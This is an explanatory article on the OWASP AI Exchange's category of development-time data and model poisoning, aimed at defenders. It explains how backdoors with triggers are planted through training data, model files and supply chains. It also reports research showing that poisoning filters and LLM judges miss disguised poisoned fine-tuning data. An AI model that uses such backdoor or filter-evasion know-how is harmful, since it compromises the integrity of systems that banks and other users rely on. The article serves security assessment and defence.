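# Data and Model Poisoning During Development in the OWASP AI Exchange

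## What the category covers and how it is divided

The OWASP AI Exchange is a free online guide to security threats against AI systems and how to reduce them. OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a non-profit foundation that publishes guidance on software security. The guide groups some threats under the heading "broad model poisoning development-time", which covers attacks that change how an AI model behaves by tampering with the data it learns from, the model itself, or the software and settings that produce it. A typical case is a bank's fraud detector that lets certain payments through because someone altered its training data months earlier.

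### The Exchange and its standing

Rob van der Veer, Chief AI Officer at Software Improvement Group, started the project in October 2022 as the AI Security and Privacy Guide. It took its present name a year later, and OWASP made it a Flagship project in March 2025. Its authors edit the text continuously on GitHub, a site for shared code and documents, so the guide has no yearly editions and its wording can change at any time. In August 2025 OWASP counted over 70 authors and over 200 pages. A year later, OWASP's *AI Security Overview* reported more than 170 authors, and by November 2026 the home page of OWASP's *AI Exchange* gave the guide's length as 384 pages. Anyone may reuse the text without permission or credit.

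Much of the guide's influence comes through formal standards. OWASP has contributed 70 pages to each of two documents, which now stand at different stages:

- ISO/IEC 27090 is an international standard on security threats to AI systems. Work on it began in 2022, and ISO/IEC (2026) published it on 14 October 2026. It offers guidance, about a page for each threat by the count of the consultancy IsecT in *ISO/IEC 27090* (2026), and data and model poisoning are among the threats.
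- prEN 18282 is the draft security standard for high-risk systems under the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC sent it out for public comment on 7 May 2026, and DIN (2026), the German standards body, took comments until 15 July. The catalogue entry for CEN and CENELEC's *prEN 18282* has 12 January 2027 as the publication date.

The European draft may change little before then. CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided that standards for the AI Act can skip the final formal vote if the comment round ends positively, in which case the comments are left for the next version. After publication, companies that follow the standard are presumed to comply with the law only once the EU cites the standard in its Official Journal.

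OWASP itself describes the guide as "the consensus on AI security and privacy". Agreement between the guide and the standards only weakly supports this claim, because some of the same people write both. Van der Veer works on ISO/IEC 27090 and is a co-editor of the AI Act standard. CEN and CENELEC adapted their definition of data poisoning from a draft of ISO/IEC 27090. The alternative name "causative attack" appears both there and in the Exchange.

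### Where a model's behaviour comes from

A machine-learning model learns its rules from examples, whereas in ordinary software a programmer writes them. To build a fraud detector, for example, developers collect past payments and label each one as fraud or not fraud. The model's parameters, also called weights, are numbers that determine what output it computes for a given input. A model often has millions or billions of them, and their values are more or less arbitrary at the start of training. The training program runs a payment through the model, compares the output with the label, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this over the whole dataset, usually many times. Developers can later continue training on a smaller, more specific dataset, which is called fine-tuning.

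An attacker can change a model's behaviour in two basic ways. One is to change the examples used to train it. The other is to directly change its parameters or whatever produces them.

Neither kind of change is easy to find by inspection. If a programmer hid a rule in conventional software to approve any payment of exactly 4,137.22 euros, a colleague could find it by reading the code. A model that learned the same rule from poisoned examples would store it across many parameters, which, as OWASP's *Development-time threats* puts it, "make no sense to the human eye". A reviewer can read the training data one record at a time, but there may be millions of records, the reviewer does not know which pattern to look for, and a poisoned record can look like an ordinary one or an accidental labelling mistake. Some datasets contain only links to the data. LAION-400M, a large image dataset used for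 training, is one of these, and whoever controls the address behind a link can replace the image after a reviewer has checked it.

Testing is still possible, but it shows a model's behaviour only on the inputs the tester tries. OWASP warns in its introduction to AI engineering that evaluation "does not prove correctness" and that results depend on the chosen data, the model version and the assumed attacker.

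### The definition and its three parts

OWASP defines broad model poisoning as an attacker's manipulation of "development elements", in the engineering environment or the supply chain, to alter the model's behaviour. False facts that enter training data by accident can do the same damage, but OWASP treats them as a data quality issue outside the scope of security. Poisoning harms the integrity of the model's behaviour, with consequences such as failing fraud detection, unsafe decisions and legal liability. OWASP puts theft of data or models during development in a separate group of threats.

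Data poisoning is manipulation of the data a model learns from. OWASP lists five ways in:

- An attacker breaks into the database where developers store the data and changes it there.
- An attacker changes the data on the way to that storage, for instance by hacking into a transfer.
- An attacker changes the data at a supplier, before the developers obtain them. The supplier can also be the attacker.
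- An attacker changes the data at a supplier who trains a model on them and then delivers the model.
- An attacker feeds false data into a system in operation that later learns from what it collects. OWASP's example is a set of fake accounts that post positive reviews until a shop's system recommends the product more often.

The last of these needs no break-in, since the attacker uses the product much as a customer would. OWASP adds that insiders could carry out several of these attacks. Insiders are a type of attacker rather than another place of attack, but they matter for defence because a data engineer, for example, may already have permission to change the records. IsecT criticises ISO/IEC 27090 for largely disregarding insiders, so an organisation that relies on the standard alone could overlook them.

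Development-environment model poisoning targets the model and the software used to build it, leaving the training data intact. The most obvious target is the file of stored parameters, because someone who can write to it can alter individual numbers or substitute a different model. Other targets are the architecture (the arrangement of layers that process the model's input), the training code, the configuration and the software libraries they depend on. OWASP also includes malicious code inside the model's files. Some frameworks let developers add custom layers containing arbitrary code, and some file formats can execute commands when a program loads (deserialises) the model.

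This last kind of attack fits the definition awkwardly because it may give the attacker control of the computer that loads the model without changing the model's answers. CEN and CENELEC define the "model deserialization attack" separately from model poisoning, which seems cleaner.

Data poisoning and development-environment model poisoning differ in what the attacker alters, while supply-chain model poisoning is distinguished by whose model is attacked. An attacker manipulates a trained model at its maker or in transit, and another organisation unknowingly uses it, either as it is or after fine-tuning that does not remove the unwanted behaviour. The attacker may have poisoned the maker's training data or changed the parameters directly. Which method was used often makes no practical difference to the receiving organisation, because it could not have protected the parameters when the attack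 happened and commonly has no training data to inspect.

### Backdoors and sabotage

OWASP also classifies data poisoning by the inputs on which the model misbehaves. Sabotage poisoning makes a model behave badly on ordinary inputs. OWASP's example is an autonomous missile that finds its targets by camera. An attacker breaks into the training database and adds pictures of houses labeled as fighter planes. The model learns the association, and the missile attacks houses. Because houses are common, a good set of test images will contain some, so testers have a fair chance of seeing the mistake before anyone uses the missile.

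A more careful attacker labels only houses with white crosses on their doors as fighter planes, so the model handles every other house correctly. The model passes testing unless the testers include a house with a white cross, which they have no reason to do. The attacker can then paint a cross on the door of any house they want the missile to hit. This is a backdoor, and the cross is its trigger, the pattern in an input that sets off the unwanted behaviour. A trigger can also be something other than a visible mark, such as the specific amount of money that the poisoned model has learned to ignore in OWASP's fraud example.

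OWASP now calls the backdoor attack "targeted data poisoning", where "targeted" refers to the narrow set of inputs that the attack affects. The name can mislead because an attacker who sabotages a model may have an equally precise aim, such as ruining one competitor's product.

The claim that sabotage is "relatively easy to detect" holds well for a camera system with a limited number of object types, but less well for a large language model, a system that generates text. OWASP counts as sabotage the planting of false facts on the internet so that such a model repeats them in answer to regular questions. The range of regular questions is practically unlimited, and a tester who never asks about the planted fact will miss it, just as a tester who never shows the camera a white cross will miss that problem. In such a system, the two categories differ less in how hard the damage is to find than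 in how likely users are to encounter it by chance.

OWASP discusses backdoors and sabotage under data poisoning, but an attacker can also produce either by changing the model's parameters. CEN and CENELEC list hidden behaviour, backdoors and degraded performance as possible results of model poisoning.

### How the division has changed since 2024

Continuous editing has changed the names and scope of the category's parts. The table compares the May 2024 version of OWASP's *Development-time threats* with the August 2025 guide and the December 2026 text.

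| | May 2024 | August 2025 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heading for attacks on the model during one's own development | Development-time model poisoning | Development-environment model poisoning | Direct development-time model poisoning |
| Heading for manipulated models from others | Transfer learning attack | Supply-chain model poisoning | Supply-chain model poisoning |
| Main name for poisoning with a trigger | Backdoors | Backdoors | Targeted data poisoning |
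| Place of the distinction between backdoors and sabotage | Introduction to the whole category | Data poisoning | Data poisoning |
| In-context data as a target of data poisoning | Not in the definition | Included | Included |
| Insiders among the routes for data poisoning | No | No | Yes |

Renaming "transfer learning attack" to "supply-chain model poisoning" corrected a name that was too narrow. Transfer learning means training an existing model further for a new task, but the May 2024 definition also covered manipulated models that the recipient used without further training. The current text uses the old term only when the recipient does train the model further. A 2024 risk assessment that lists "transfer learning attack" therefore needs rechecking, since a reader who applies today's meaning would leave out models that the organisation uses unchanged.

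The other renaming is incomplete. As of December 2026 the heading is "Direct development-time model poisoning", but the introduction to the category and a newer passage on AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves) still use "development-environment model poisoning" for the same threat. "Direct" presumably distinguishes it from data poisoning, which reaches the model only through training. In May 2024 OWASP gave altered parameters in storage as the example of this threat, and it later added malicious layers, changes to the architecture and deserialisation attacks.

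In May 2024, OWASP recommended protecting the development environment and also assuming that the training data "has been compromised". The December 2026 text no longer includes the advice to assume compromise. The definition of one control, MODEL ENSEMBLE, also changed in that period. An organisation that cites the Exchange in a contract or an audit would benefit from giving the date and keeping a copy of the guide, which OWASP offers in full as a PDF.

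### Where the boundaries blur

A model that a supplier trained on poisoned data fits two of the three parts. OWASP lists it among the routes for data poisoning, and its definition of supply-chain model poisoning also covers it. The data-poisoning label is useful to the supplier, who holds the data and can examine them. For the customer, the supply-chain label is more useful because it focuses on where the model came from and what can still be done with a finished model. OWASP describes the threat in terms of third-party models, but its supply-chain advice also counts other departments of the same organisation as suppliers.

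Corrupted software libraries are also easy to misclassify. They arrive through the supply chain, but supply-chain model poisoning covers only supplied models. A library that secretly rewrites training records is a case of data poisoning, while one that alters the parameters during training is a case of development-environment model poisoning. Federated learning falls between these two categories. Many organisations or devices train copies of a model locally and send their updates to a central server. A dishonest participant can poison its local data or tamper with its update, and the server receives only the update in both cases.

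The boundary with runtime threats is even less clear. Many systems based on language models use retrieval-augmented generation: when a user asks a question, the system fetches documents from a repository and adds them to the model's input. OWASP counts manipulation of such in-context data as data poisoning because the documents, like training data, serve to control the model's behaviour. Yet the system uses the repository while it runs, and OWASP also lists "augmentation data manipulation" as a separate runtime threat. A poisoned document affects an answer only when the system retrieves it, and deleting it from the repository stops it affecting later answers. The effects of poisoned training data, however, remain in the model's parameters even after someone deletes the data. For a team choosing defences, the runtime entry is usually the better place to record the risk, with a reference to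 data poisoning so that nobody concludes that the repository needs less protection than a training set.

If a system keeps learning from what its users enter, an attacker can poison it during operation. This is still data poisoning, because the attack changes the model through training. If an attacker instead overwrites the parameters of a model already in use, OWASP calls the threat "runtime model poisoning". It falls outside the development-time category, even though the file may have been identical to one in the development environment before the attack.

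## Deciding which kinds of poisoning apply and which controls to use

Few systems face every form of poisoning, and many of the controls are expensive. OWASP therefore offers a risk analysis. To find out which threats are possible, organizations answer questions about who builds a system and what it does. They then estimate the likelihood and impact of those threats to decide which are worth treating.

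Consider an invented bank with two models:

- The bank trained a fraud detector from scratch on its own transactions, using customer reports of fraud as labels. It retrains the detector every month, and the detector releases or holds payments automatically.
- The bank also downloaded a free language model and fine-tuned it once on old case notes. This model summarises customers' messages for the fraud investigators and can do nothing else.

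### Which forms apply to which model

Which kinds of poisoning apply depends first on who trains or fine-tunes the model. If a supplier does, OWASP identifies the threat as supply-chain model poisoning. If the organisation does, the threats are data poisoning and development-environment model poisoning.

The bank trains the fraud detector itself, so data poisoning and development-environment model poisoning apply. Supply-chain model poisoning does not apply, because the bank did not start from anyone else's model.

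All three forms apply to the language model, because its publisher trained it and the bank then trained it further. OWASP words the question as a choice between "the supplier" and "you", so a team that stops at the first answer that fits could overlook either the downloaded model or its own fine-tuning data. It is better to record responsibilities for each component instead of giving the whole product one label, as the Exchange's introduction to AI engineering advises.

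### Where the data come from

OWASP counts data sources among the factors that affect likelihood, though it has no separate question about where training data comes from. Systems that process public data are more open to poisoning. OWASP gives the example of a lender that relies on public credit scores.

Outsiders create much of the bank's data, even though it looks private. A fraudster with several accounts could send payments of one unusual kind between them and report none as fraud. The bank would store these payments as legitimate, and the next round of training could train the detector to treat such payments as harmless. False fraud reports could instead lead the detector to hold an honest shop's payments. Neither attack requires a break-in, so restricting access to the training database would not stop them. Identity checks make both attacks harder because they limit how many accounts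 one person can open.

Collecting training data during operation increases the risk of poisoning. Each monthly retraining gives the fraudster another chance, and they can make test payments to check whether the last attempt worked. This collection also puts some training data in the live system, where OWASP notes that it needs the same protection as in the development environment.

The language model is less exposed in this respect. Its fine-tuning notes contain passages from customers' messages, but the bank used the notes only once, and customers had no reason to expect that use. New messages still reach the model as input, which creates a risk of prompt injection (instructions hidden in the input), a separate runtime threat.

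### Who would gain, and which risks the bank might accept

A successful attack is usually more harmful when the model can trigger actions. The fraud detector releases payments without human review, so a wrong output can lose money within seconds. The language model only writes summaries, which an investigator can compare with the original messages.

OWASP also recommends asking what a disgruntled employee, a competitor or someone seeking fame could gain, and whether anyone would profit from an inconspicuous attack such as a backdoor. It contrasts a spammer, who benefits whenever a filter fails, with a patient who photographs a skin complaint and normally has nothing to gain from a wrong diagnosis. A fraudster targeting the bank is like the spammer, because they would profit from every payment that used a backdoor. Sabotage is less attractive, since a general rise in missed fraud would alert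 the bank.

Other factors in likelihood include the attacker's access and budget, the risk of discovery, the number of potential attackers and the record of past incidents. OWASP gives no scale or weights for these factors, so two careful analysts can reach different ratings. The bank's risk register might reasonably look like this:

| Model | Threat | Most plausible attacker | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
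| Fraud detector | Data poisoning | Fraudsters with accounts at the bank | Reduce first |
| Fraud detector | Development-environment model poisoning | An insider who can write to the model file | Reduce |
| Language model | Supply-chain model poisoning with malicious code in the files | Anyone who can publish or replace a popular download | Reduce before loading the model |
| Language model | Supply-chain model poisoning with a backdoor | A publisher who does not know who will use the model | Accept for now |
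| Language model | Data poisoning of the case notes | A customer who guessed that the bank would use them | Accept for now |
| Language model | Development-environment model poisoning | An insider with little to gain | Accept what remains after protecting the shared environment |

OWASP allows an organisation to accept a risk when treating it would cost more than the potential impact. The bank's reasons for acceptance depend on how it uses the language model. If it later lets the model close fraud cases, a hidden trigger phrase could make the model wrongly close one, and the bank would have to revisit all three decisions. The reasons for acceptance would weaken just as much if investigators stopped reading the original messages, and that change is harder to notice because nobody formally decides on it.

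An organisation can also avoid a risk by not using AI for the task, or transfer it to someone else through insurance or outsourcing, as OWASP suggests. OWASP also lists transfer learning and federated learning as ways to transfer risk, which doesn't make sense. Fine-tuning someone else's model adds supply-chain risk, and the bank would still bear the losses from a poisoned result.

### Who is responsible for each control

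By default, the organisation that builds and deploys the system is responsible for its security. If it runs a downloaded model, it is responsible for choosing the model, checking its files and isolating it. If it fine-tunes the model, it is also responsible for the data, the training pipeline, the evaluation and the decision to release the result. For hosted components, OWASP recommends agreeing with the provider on a responsibility matrix, a table that assigns each control to one party or both.

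Controls that only a supplier can carry out should become requirements, with evidence that the supplier meets them. This works poorly for a model downloaded for free, because the publisher usually has no contract with the bank and no duty to answer its questions. If a supplier's measures remain unclear, OWASP's options are to accept the risk, add one's own protection, or use a different supplier. Having the model's parameters makes it easier to add protection, because the bank can try to remove unwanted behaviour by pruning or further training, which customers generally cannot do if they can reach a hosted model only through the provider's interface.

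### The control map

The table combines the control lists in OWASP's December 2026 text, the general controls, and the "periodic table" (the Exchange's overview of threats and controls) from an undated PDF of the guide. "Yes" means the organisation building the system can use the control against that form of poisoning. "Supplier" means only the maker of the supplied model can, and "unclear" means OWASP's lists conflict.

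| Control | Data poisoning | Development-environment model poisoning | Supply-chain model poisoning | Stage | Who can carry it out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DEV SECURITY: protect the development environment | Yes | Yes | Supplier | Development | Security staff |
| SEGREGATE DATA: keep data and parameters in separate, restricted areas | Yes | Yes | Supplier | Development | Security staff |
| CONF COMPUTE: hide data and parameters even during use | Yes | Yes | Supplier | Development | Security staff |
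| SUPPLY CHAIN MANAGE: check suppliers and what they deliver | Yes | Yes | Yes | From sourcing to integration | Security staff |
| DATA QUALITY CONTROL: look for manipulated records | Yes | No | Supplier | Before training | AI engineers |
| MORE TRAIN DATA: outnumber poisoned records | Yes | No | Supplier | Before training | AI engineers |
| TRAIN DATA DISTORTION: blur possible triggers | Yes | No | Supplier | Before training | AI engineers |
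| TRAIN ADVERSARIAL: train on deliberately altered examples | Yes | No | Supplier | Before training | AI engineers |
| POISON ROBUST MODEL: prune or retrain to remove what poisoning taught | Yes | No | Yes | After training | AI engineers with access to the parameters |
| ADVERSARIAL ROBUST DISTILLATION: train a new model to imitate the first robustly | Yes | No | Yes | After training | AI engineers |
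| MODEL ENSEMBLE: compare models trained on different parts of the data | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Training and operation | AI engineers with the training data |
| FEDERATED LEARNING: train without collecting the data centrally | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Training | AI engineers at all participants |
| CONTINUOUS VALIDATION: test the model repeatedly | Yes | Yes, by name | Yes | After training and in operation | AI engineers |
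| OVERSIGHT: check output and actions | Yes | Yes | Yes | Operation | Developers and reviewing staff |
| LEAST MODEL PRIVILEGE: limit what the model can do | Yes | Yes | Yes | Operation | Security staff |
| MODEL ALIGNMENT: train and instruct the model to behave as intended | Yes | Yes | Yes | Development and operation | AI engineers |
| AI TRANSPARENCY: tell users about the system's limits | Yes | Yes | Yes | Operation | Governance staff |
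| EXPLAINABILITY: show how the model reached a result | Yes | Yes | Yes | Operation | AI engineers |
| UNWANTED BIAS TESTING: look for unfair treatment of groups | Yes | Yes | Yes | Development and operation | AI engineers |

A "supplier" entry refers to the model as delivered. The bank can still apply DATA QUALITY CONTROL to its own fine-tuning notes, although it cannot inspect the publisher's original data.

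OWASP advises weighing each control's cost against its effect, then starting with the highest risks and the cheapest measures. The bank would therefore start by restricting who can change the fraud labels and the model file, and by checking the downloaded files before loading them. Controls that alter the training data or the learning process should come later because they can have side effects. For example, a fraud detector trained on distorted transactions might miss more cases of ordinary fraud.

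### Limiting the damage from any form of poisoning

OWASP's *General controls* recommends the last seven controls in the table for limiting the effects of unwanted behaviour. They apply to all three forms of poisoning because they do not depend on how the behaviour arose. A rule that holds large payments to new recipients works the same way whether an attacker changed the training records, the parameters or a model that the bank downloaded. It also helps when the model makes an ordinary mistake.

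OVERSIGHT consists of automatic rules and human checks on what the system does. To be useful against poisoning, the checks must include cases that the model classifies as harmless, because a backdoor in a fraud detector makes it approve fraudulent payments. Suppose the bank's investigators review a random 1 per cent of released payments, and a fraudster uses a backdoor for 100 payments. The chance that they review at least one of the 100 is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. With ten payments, it is just under 10 per cent. The reviewer must also recognise the payment as fraud, and OWASP warns that reviewers may lack the expertise or tire of approving cases that are nearly always fine.

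LEAST MODEL PRIVILEGE limits the actions a model can trigger and the data it can reach. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that a separate OWASP list for language-model applications similarly recommends fewer tools with narrower functions and permissions. The control suits the bank's language model well because a model that can only write summaries cannot move money. It helps less with the fraud detector, which has to release payments and does harm when it releases the wrong ones. Limiting the amount the detector can release without review reduces the loss but does not eliminate it.

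MODEL ALIGNMENT is a weaker safeguard here because it works through the model's training and instructions, which a poisoned model may not follow when the trigger appears. OWASP recommends combining it with external mechanisms where the risk is high.

These controls do not cover malicious code in a model file, because it can run before the model has produced any output to check. The bank needs supply-chain checks and an isolated computer for that risk.

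### What the map leaves unclear

Of the three forms of poisoning, OWASP lists CONTINUOUS VALIDATION only under development-environment model poisoning. This looks like an editing slip, because OWASP's description of the control also covers data poisoning. The control also belongs to the general group, which applies to every form. A plan to defend against data poisoning or a poisoned downloaded model should therefore include it, even though it typically misses backdoors.

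The inconsistency about FEDERATED LEARNING is more serious. The periodic table lists it as a control for all three forms of poisoning in both the August 2025 guide and the undated PDF. The December 2026 text omits it from the lists for the individual forms and warns that federated learning requires additional controls against poisoning.

OWASP recommends federated learning mainly for confidentiality, because participants do not have to pool their data. The method lowers the risk that all the data leak but raises the risk that some do.

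In federated learning, every participant is another possible attacker. Suppose the bank trains a detector with nine others, and the server averages their updates equally to form the new model. Each update counts for one tenth, but a dishonest bank can make its change ten times as large so that it has its full effect after averaging, unless the server limits the size of updates. The server also never receives the training records, so it cannot search them for poisoned ones. Because the data is spread out, someone who breaks into one database can alter only part of the training set, but this is a weak reason to count federated learning as protection against poisoning. A team should use it for confidentiality and assess the extra poisoning risk separately.

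The lists are also inconsistent about supplied models. OWASP says that the recipient can still use MODEL ENSEMBLE, but also assigns it to the supplier as one of the controls for broad model poisoning. As defined, the control requires splitting the training set, which the recipient of a finished model rarely has. The bank could compare several publishers' models, but that is a different measure. OWASP recommends POISON ROBUST MODEL for supplied models in the detailed text but omits it for them in the periodic table. The detailed text is the better guide, since OWASP states that the control works on models from external sources.

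### Matching the category to other frameworks and the AI Act

An organisation that must show compliance may have to report the same risk under several headings. The closest matches are:

| Framework | Data poisoning | Development-environment model poisoning | Supply-chain model poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications, 2026 | LLM05 | LLM05 | LLM04 |
| OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications, 2025 | LLM04 | LLM04 | LLM03 |
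| MITRE ATLAS | AML.T0020, Poison Training Data | AML.T0018, Manipulate AI Model | AML.T0010, supply chain compromise |
| NIST AI 100-2, 2025 | Sections 2.3.1 to 2.3.3 | Section 2.3.4 | Section 2.3.4 |
| EU AI Act, Article 15(5) | "Data poisoning" | No specific term | "Model poisoning" |

The Top 10 lists the main risks for applications built on large language models. OWASP (2026) released the current edition on 3 August 2026. Data and Model Poisoning moved from fourth place to fifth and, according to the security company Invicti, now includes the subversion of fine-tuning. Supply Chain is now fourth, so "LLM04" without a year is ambiguous. The list does not cover the bank's fraud detector, but OWASP's separate machine-learning list has an entry that does, ML02:2023.

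MITRE ATLAS is a catalogue of attackers' techniques. One attack can involve several entries, because publishing a poisoned dataset and poisoning a victim's training data are separate techniques. Cyber Security News reports that an appendix to the 2026 Top 10 maps each risk to ATLAS, which removes some of the work of finding the relevant entries for attacks on language models.

NIST AI 100-2, the US standards institute's classification of attacks on AI, was last revised in March 2025. It separates targeted poisoning, which changes the result for particular inputs, from backdoor poisoning, which needs a trigger. The Exchange calls the backdoor attack "targeted data poisoning" and refers readers to NIST's section 2.3.2, which covers targeted poisoning. The section to cite for a backdoor is 2.3.3.

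Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to have suitable protection against attacks, including poisoning. It uses "model poisoning" to mean manipulating pre-trained components used in training, which is closest to the Exchange's supply-chain form. It does not specifically name an insider's change to the bank's own parameters, but its general duty to resist tampering may cover it. The Act classes credit scoring of individuals as high-risk but exempts systems for detecting financial fraud, so that category would not bring the bank's detector under Article 15.

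As adopted in 2024, the Act applied these duties to uses such as credit scoring from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as 2 December 2027, so a compliance plan should use the date in the current version of the Act.

The Exchange's table of AI Act duties links Article 10, on data, to DATA QUALITY CONTROL but has no row for Article 15. OWASP suggests keeping a compliance record that traces each requirement through its applicability, the risk, the control and the control's owner to the evidence and review status. A bank with a credit-scoring model could enter Article 15 as the requirement, poisoned repayment records as the risk, DATA QUALITY CONTROL as the control, the head of data engineering as its owner and the results of the latest check as evidence.

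## Controls against poisoned training data

Developers who suspect that their training data is poisoned can try to remove the poisoned data, add clean data to outnumber it, distort the data to weaken the poison's effect, train the model to ignore small alterations, or train several models so that the poison reaches only some of them. OWASP describes a control for each approach and explains how it should work, but gives no measurements of how well any of them work.

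### DATA QUALITY CONTROL: removing poisoned records

The simplest check for tampering uses hashes. A hash is a short code computed from a record, and it changes if the record changes. Developers store the hashes in a safe place and recompute them before training. A mismatch reveals changes made in storage or in transit. The check misses records that were already poisoned when they arrived, such as a fraudster's own payments in the bank's data, because their hashes still match.

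OWASP therefore also lists methods that search for suspicious records:

- Outlier detection flags records that lie far from the others, such as a payment with an odd combination of amount, time and country.
- Spectral signatures and activation clustering look for records that a trained model processes in an unusual way.
- Reject on Negative Impact (RONI) measures how much a record harms the model's performance and discards those that do harm.

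RONI suits sabotage better than backdoors, because the records that create a backdoor do not harm performance on ordinary inputs.

The spectral signatures method detects poisoned records by what they have in common. For each record i in a class, let aᵢ be the list of numbers that an inner layer of the model computes for it, and let ā be the class average. The method finds the direction v along which these lists vary most and gives each record the score ((aᵢ − ā) · v)². *SCRUB-FL* (2026) explains that a shared trigger makes poisoned records line up, so they tend to score high. Activation clustering uses the same lists but sorts each class into two groups and treats a clearly smaller group as suspect. Both methods need a model already trained on the suspect data, so developers have to train one, filter the data, and then train again from scratch.

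When poisoned records are rare, even a good filter can flag far more clean records than poisoned ones. Suppose 250 of 1,000,000 records are poisoned, and a filter catches 90 per cent of them while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of the clean ones. It flags 225 poisoned records and about 10,000 clean ones, so roughly one flagged record in 45 is poisoned. At a minute each, a person would need about 170 hours to check them. Deleting them all without checking would remove only about 1 per cent of the data, but these are likely to be unusual records, such as the rare honest payments that are most important for training a fraud detector. *TraceGuard* (2026) adds that filters can remove a larger share of records from some data sources than from others, and that a removal does not prove the contributor meant harm.

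OWASP suggests two thresholds, one for deleting records that deviate strongly and a lower one for investigating the rest. This reduces the work but doesn't catch the 25 poisoned records the filter missed. An attacker who expects the filter can also start with ten times as many poisoned records.

Attackers can also design poisoned records to evade outlier filters. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, tested five such filters, each of which discarded the most unusual 5 per cent of every class. None of the existing attacks they tried got past these filters. They then designed attacks in which the poisoned records made one another look normal. Adding 3 per cent poisoned data raised a spam filter's error rate from 3 to 24 per cent. These were sabotage attacks on simple linear models, and the attacker knew the training method and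 the test data, so the result is close to a worst case.

#### Recent tests of the filters

In *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection*, Tamang (2026) tested the two model-based methods on small chest X-rays and on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 training photographs in ten classes. The trigger was a bright square in the corner. For spectral signatures, the table gives the chance that a randomly chosen poisoned image scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

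| Share of images poisoned | Clustering, X-rays: poison found | Clustering, CIFAR-10: poison found | Spectral score, X-rays | Spectral score, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99.6% | 91.6% | 0.986 | 0.934 |
| 5% | 99.8% | 96.0% | 0.940 | 0.811 |
| 10% | 99.5% | 0% | 0.894 | 0.545 |

Clustering and the spectral method both failed on CIFAR-10 at a 10 per cent poisoning rate, although the backdoor worked on 97 per cent of the test images. The attack had added 5,000 poisoned images to a class of 5,000, so half the class was poisoned. Tamang's tool flags the smaller group only if it makes up at most 35 per cent of the class, which probably explains why clustering found nothing. Tamang has no explanation for why the spectral method failed. A much simpler check of class sizes could have caught this attack, since one class had doubled.

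False alarms were also unpredictable. On clean CIFAR-10 data, clustering flagged no images in three training runs but 3.5 and 3.0 per cent of them in the other two.

*Clustering Unsupervised Representations as Defense against Poisoning Attacks* (2026) reports that a related method, applied to spoken commands, removed over 98 per cent of the poisoned recordings in most cases and never more than 8 per cent of the clean ones. However, a few dozen remaining poisoned recordings were enough to sharply raise the attack's success rate.

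Filters have done worst on poisoned text written to look ordinary. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested filters on fine-tuning data in which about 2 per cent of the examples were poisoned. Most of the filters found none of the poisoned examples, and the best one missed more than half.

*Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that poisons fine-tuning data so that models favour a chosen person, religion or country, using answers that do not openly praise it. Two filters, one based on word frequencies and one using a language model as a judge, caught every example of a standard backdoor attack but under 6 per cent of the *Phantom Transfer* examples. A judge that knew exactly how the attack worked caught more than an uninformed one, but still at most 5.8 per cent. When GPT-4.1 Mini was fine-tuned on data filtered with spectral signatures,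 it still named the attacker's choice as its favourite in 36 to 78 per cent of answers, depending on the subject.

All the examples in the main experiments were poisoned, which put methods that look for an unusual minority at a disadvantage. This does not explain the informed judge's poor performance, since it could assess each example on its content. Filtering is worth doing against crude triggers and clumsy tampering, but a clean result is weak evidence that a text dataset is safe.

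### MORE TRAIN DATA: outnumbering the poison

OWASP suggests adding so much clean data that the model "forgets" the poisoned samples, provided there are few of them. It warns that the model may also forget rare but legitimate cases. Developers can obtain more data through augmentation, which creates slight variations of existing records. If they do this before filtering, they multiply the poisoned samples along with the clean ones, so the poisoned share stays the same.

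Outnumbering poisoned records with clean ones makes sense when the two conflict on the same inputs. If fraudsters label some ordinary-looking thefts as legitimate, adding correctly labelled thefts of that kind will counteract them. A backdoor is different because clean records seldom contain the trigger. If the trigger is one exact payment amount that appears only in the attacker's records, the model learns nothing about that amount from a million ordinary payments.

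Experiments on language models support this distinction. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, planting documents in the training data that taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The number of poisoned documents needed hardly depended on the size of the model or its dataset. Attacks with 100 documents failed, but 250 were enough at every size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, the 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training text.

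The team found the same pattern in fine-tuning, with a backdoor that made a model comply with harmful requests. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. The backdoors were simple, and the team did not test whether those planted during pretraining would survive the safety training that usually follows.

#### When clean data strengthen a backdoor

Adding clean data can even strengthen the effect of poisoned data. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the language model Qwen3-8B on 5,000 lists of numbers. A copy of the model, instructed to answer in German, had written the lists, and every request for a list contained the name Michael. The fine-tuned model never answered in German. When the team added 100,000 lists that an ordinary copy had written for other users, the model gave German answers to 72 per cent of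 questions that mentioned Michael and still answered everyone else in English.

The reason seems to be contrast. In the poisoned lists, the name and the number task always occur together, so training cannot tell which of them goes with the German behaviour, and it favours the task. Clean lists show the same task without the name or the behaviour, which leaves the name as the explanation. Clarke and colleagues express this in a simple formula for the strength of the backdoor, on a scale from 0 to 1:

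L = 1 / (1 + c/p + c/(a + q·n))

In this formula, p is the number of poisoned examples, n is the number of clean ones, and q is how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c represent how hard it is for training to link the behaviour to the task and to the trigger, respectively. With the paper's illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, and with 5,000 poisoned examples, L is about 0.03 without clean data and 0.76 with 100,000 closely matching clean examples. Adding clean data does not reduce the term c/p, so a backdoor still needs enough poisoned examples, about 500 in the experiment.

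The formula fits the general pattern but not every detail. For instance, a very large amount of clean data weakened the backdoor once training averaged fewer than one poisoned example per step. Unrelated clean data did not produce the German backdoor at all.

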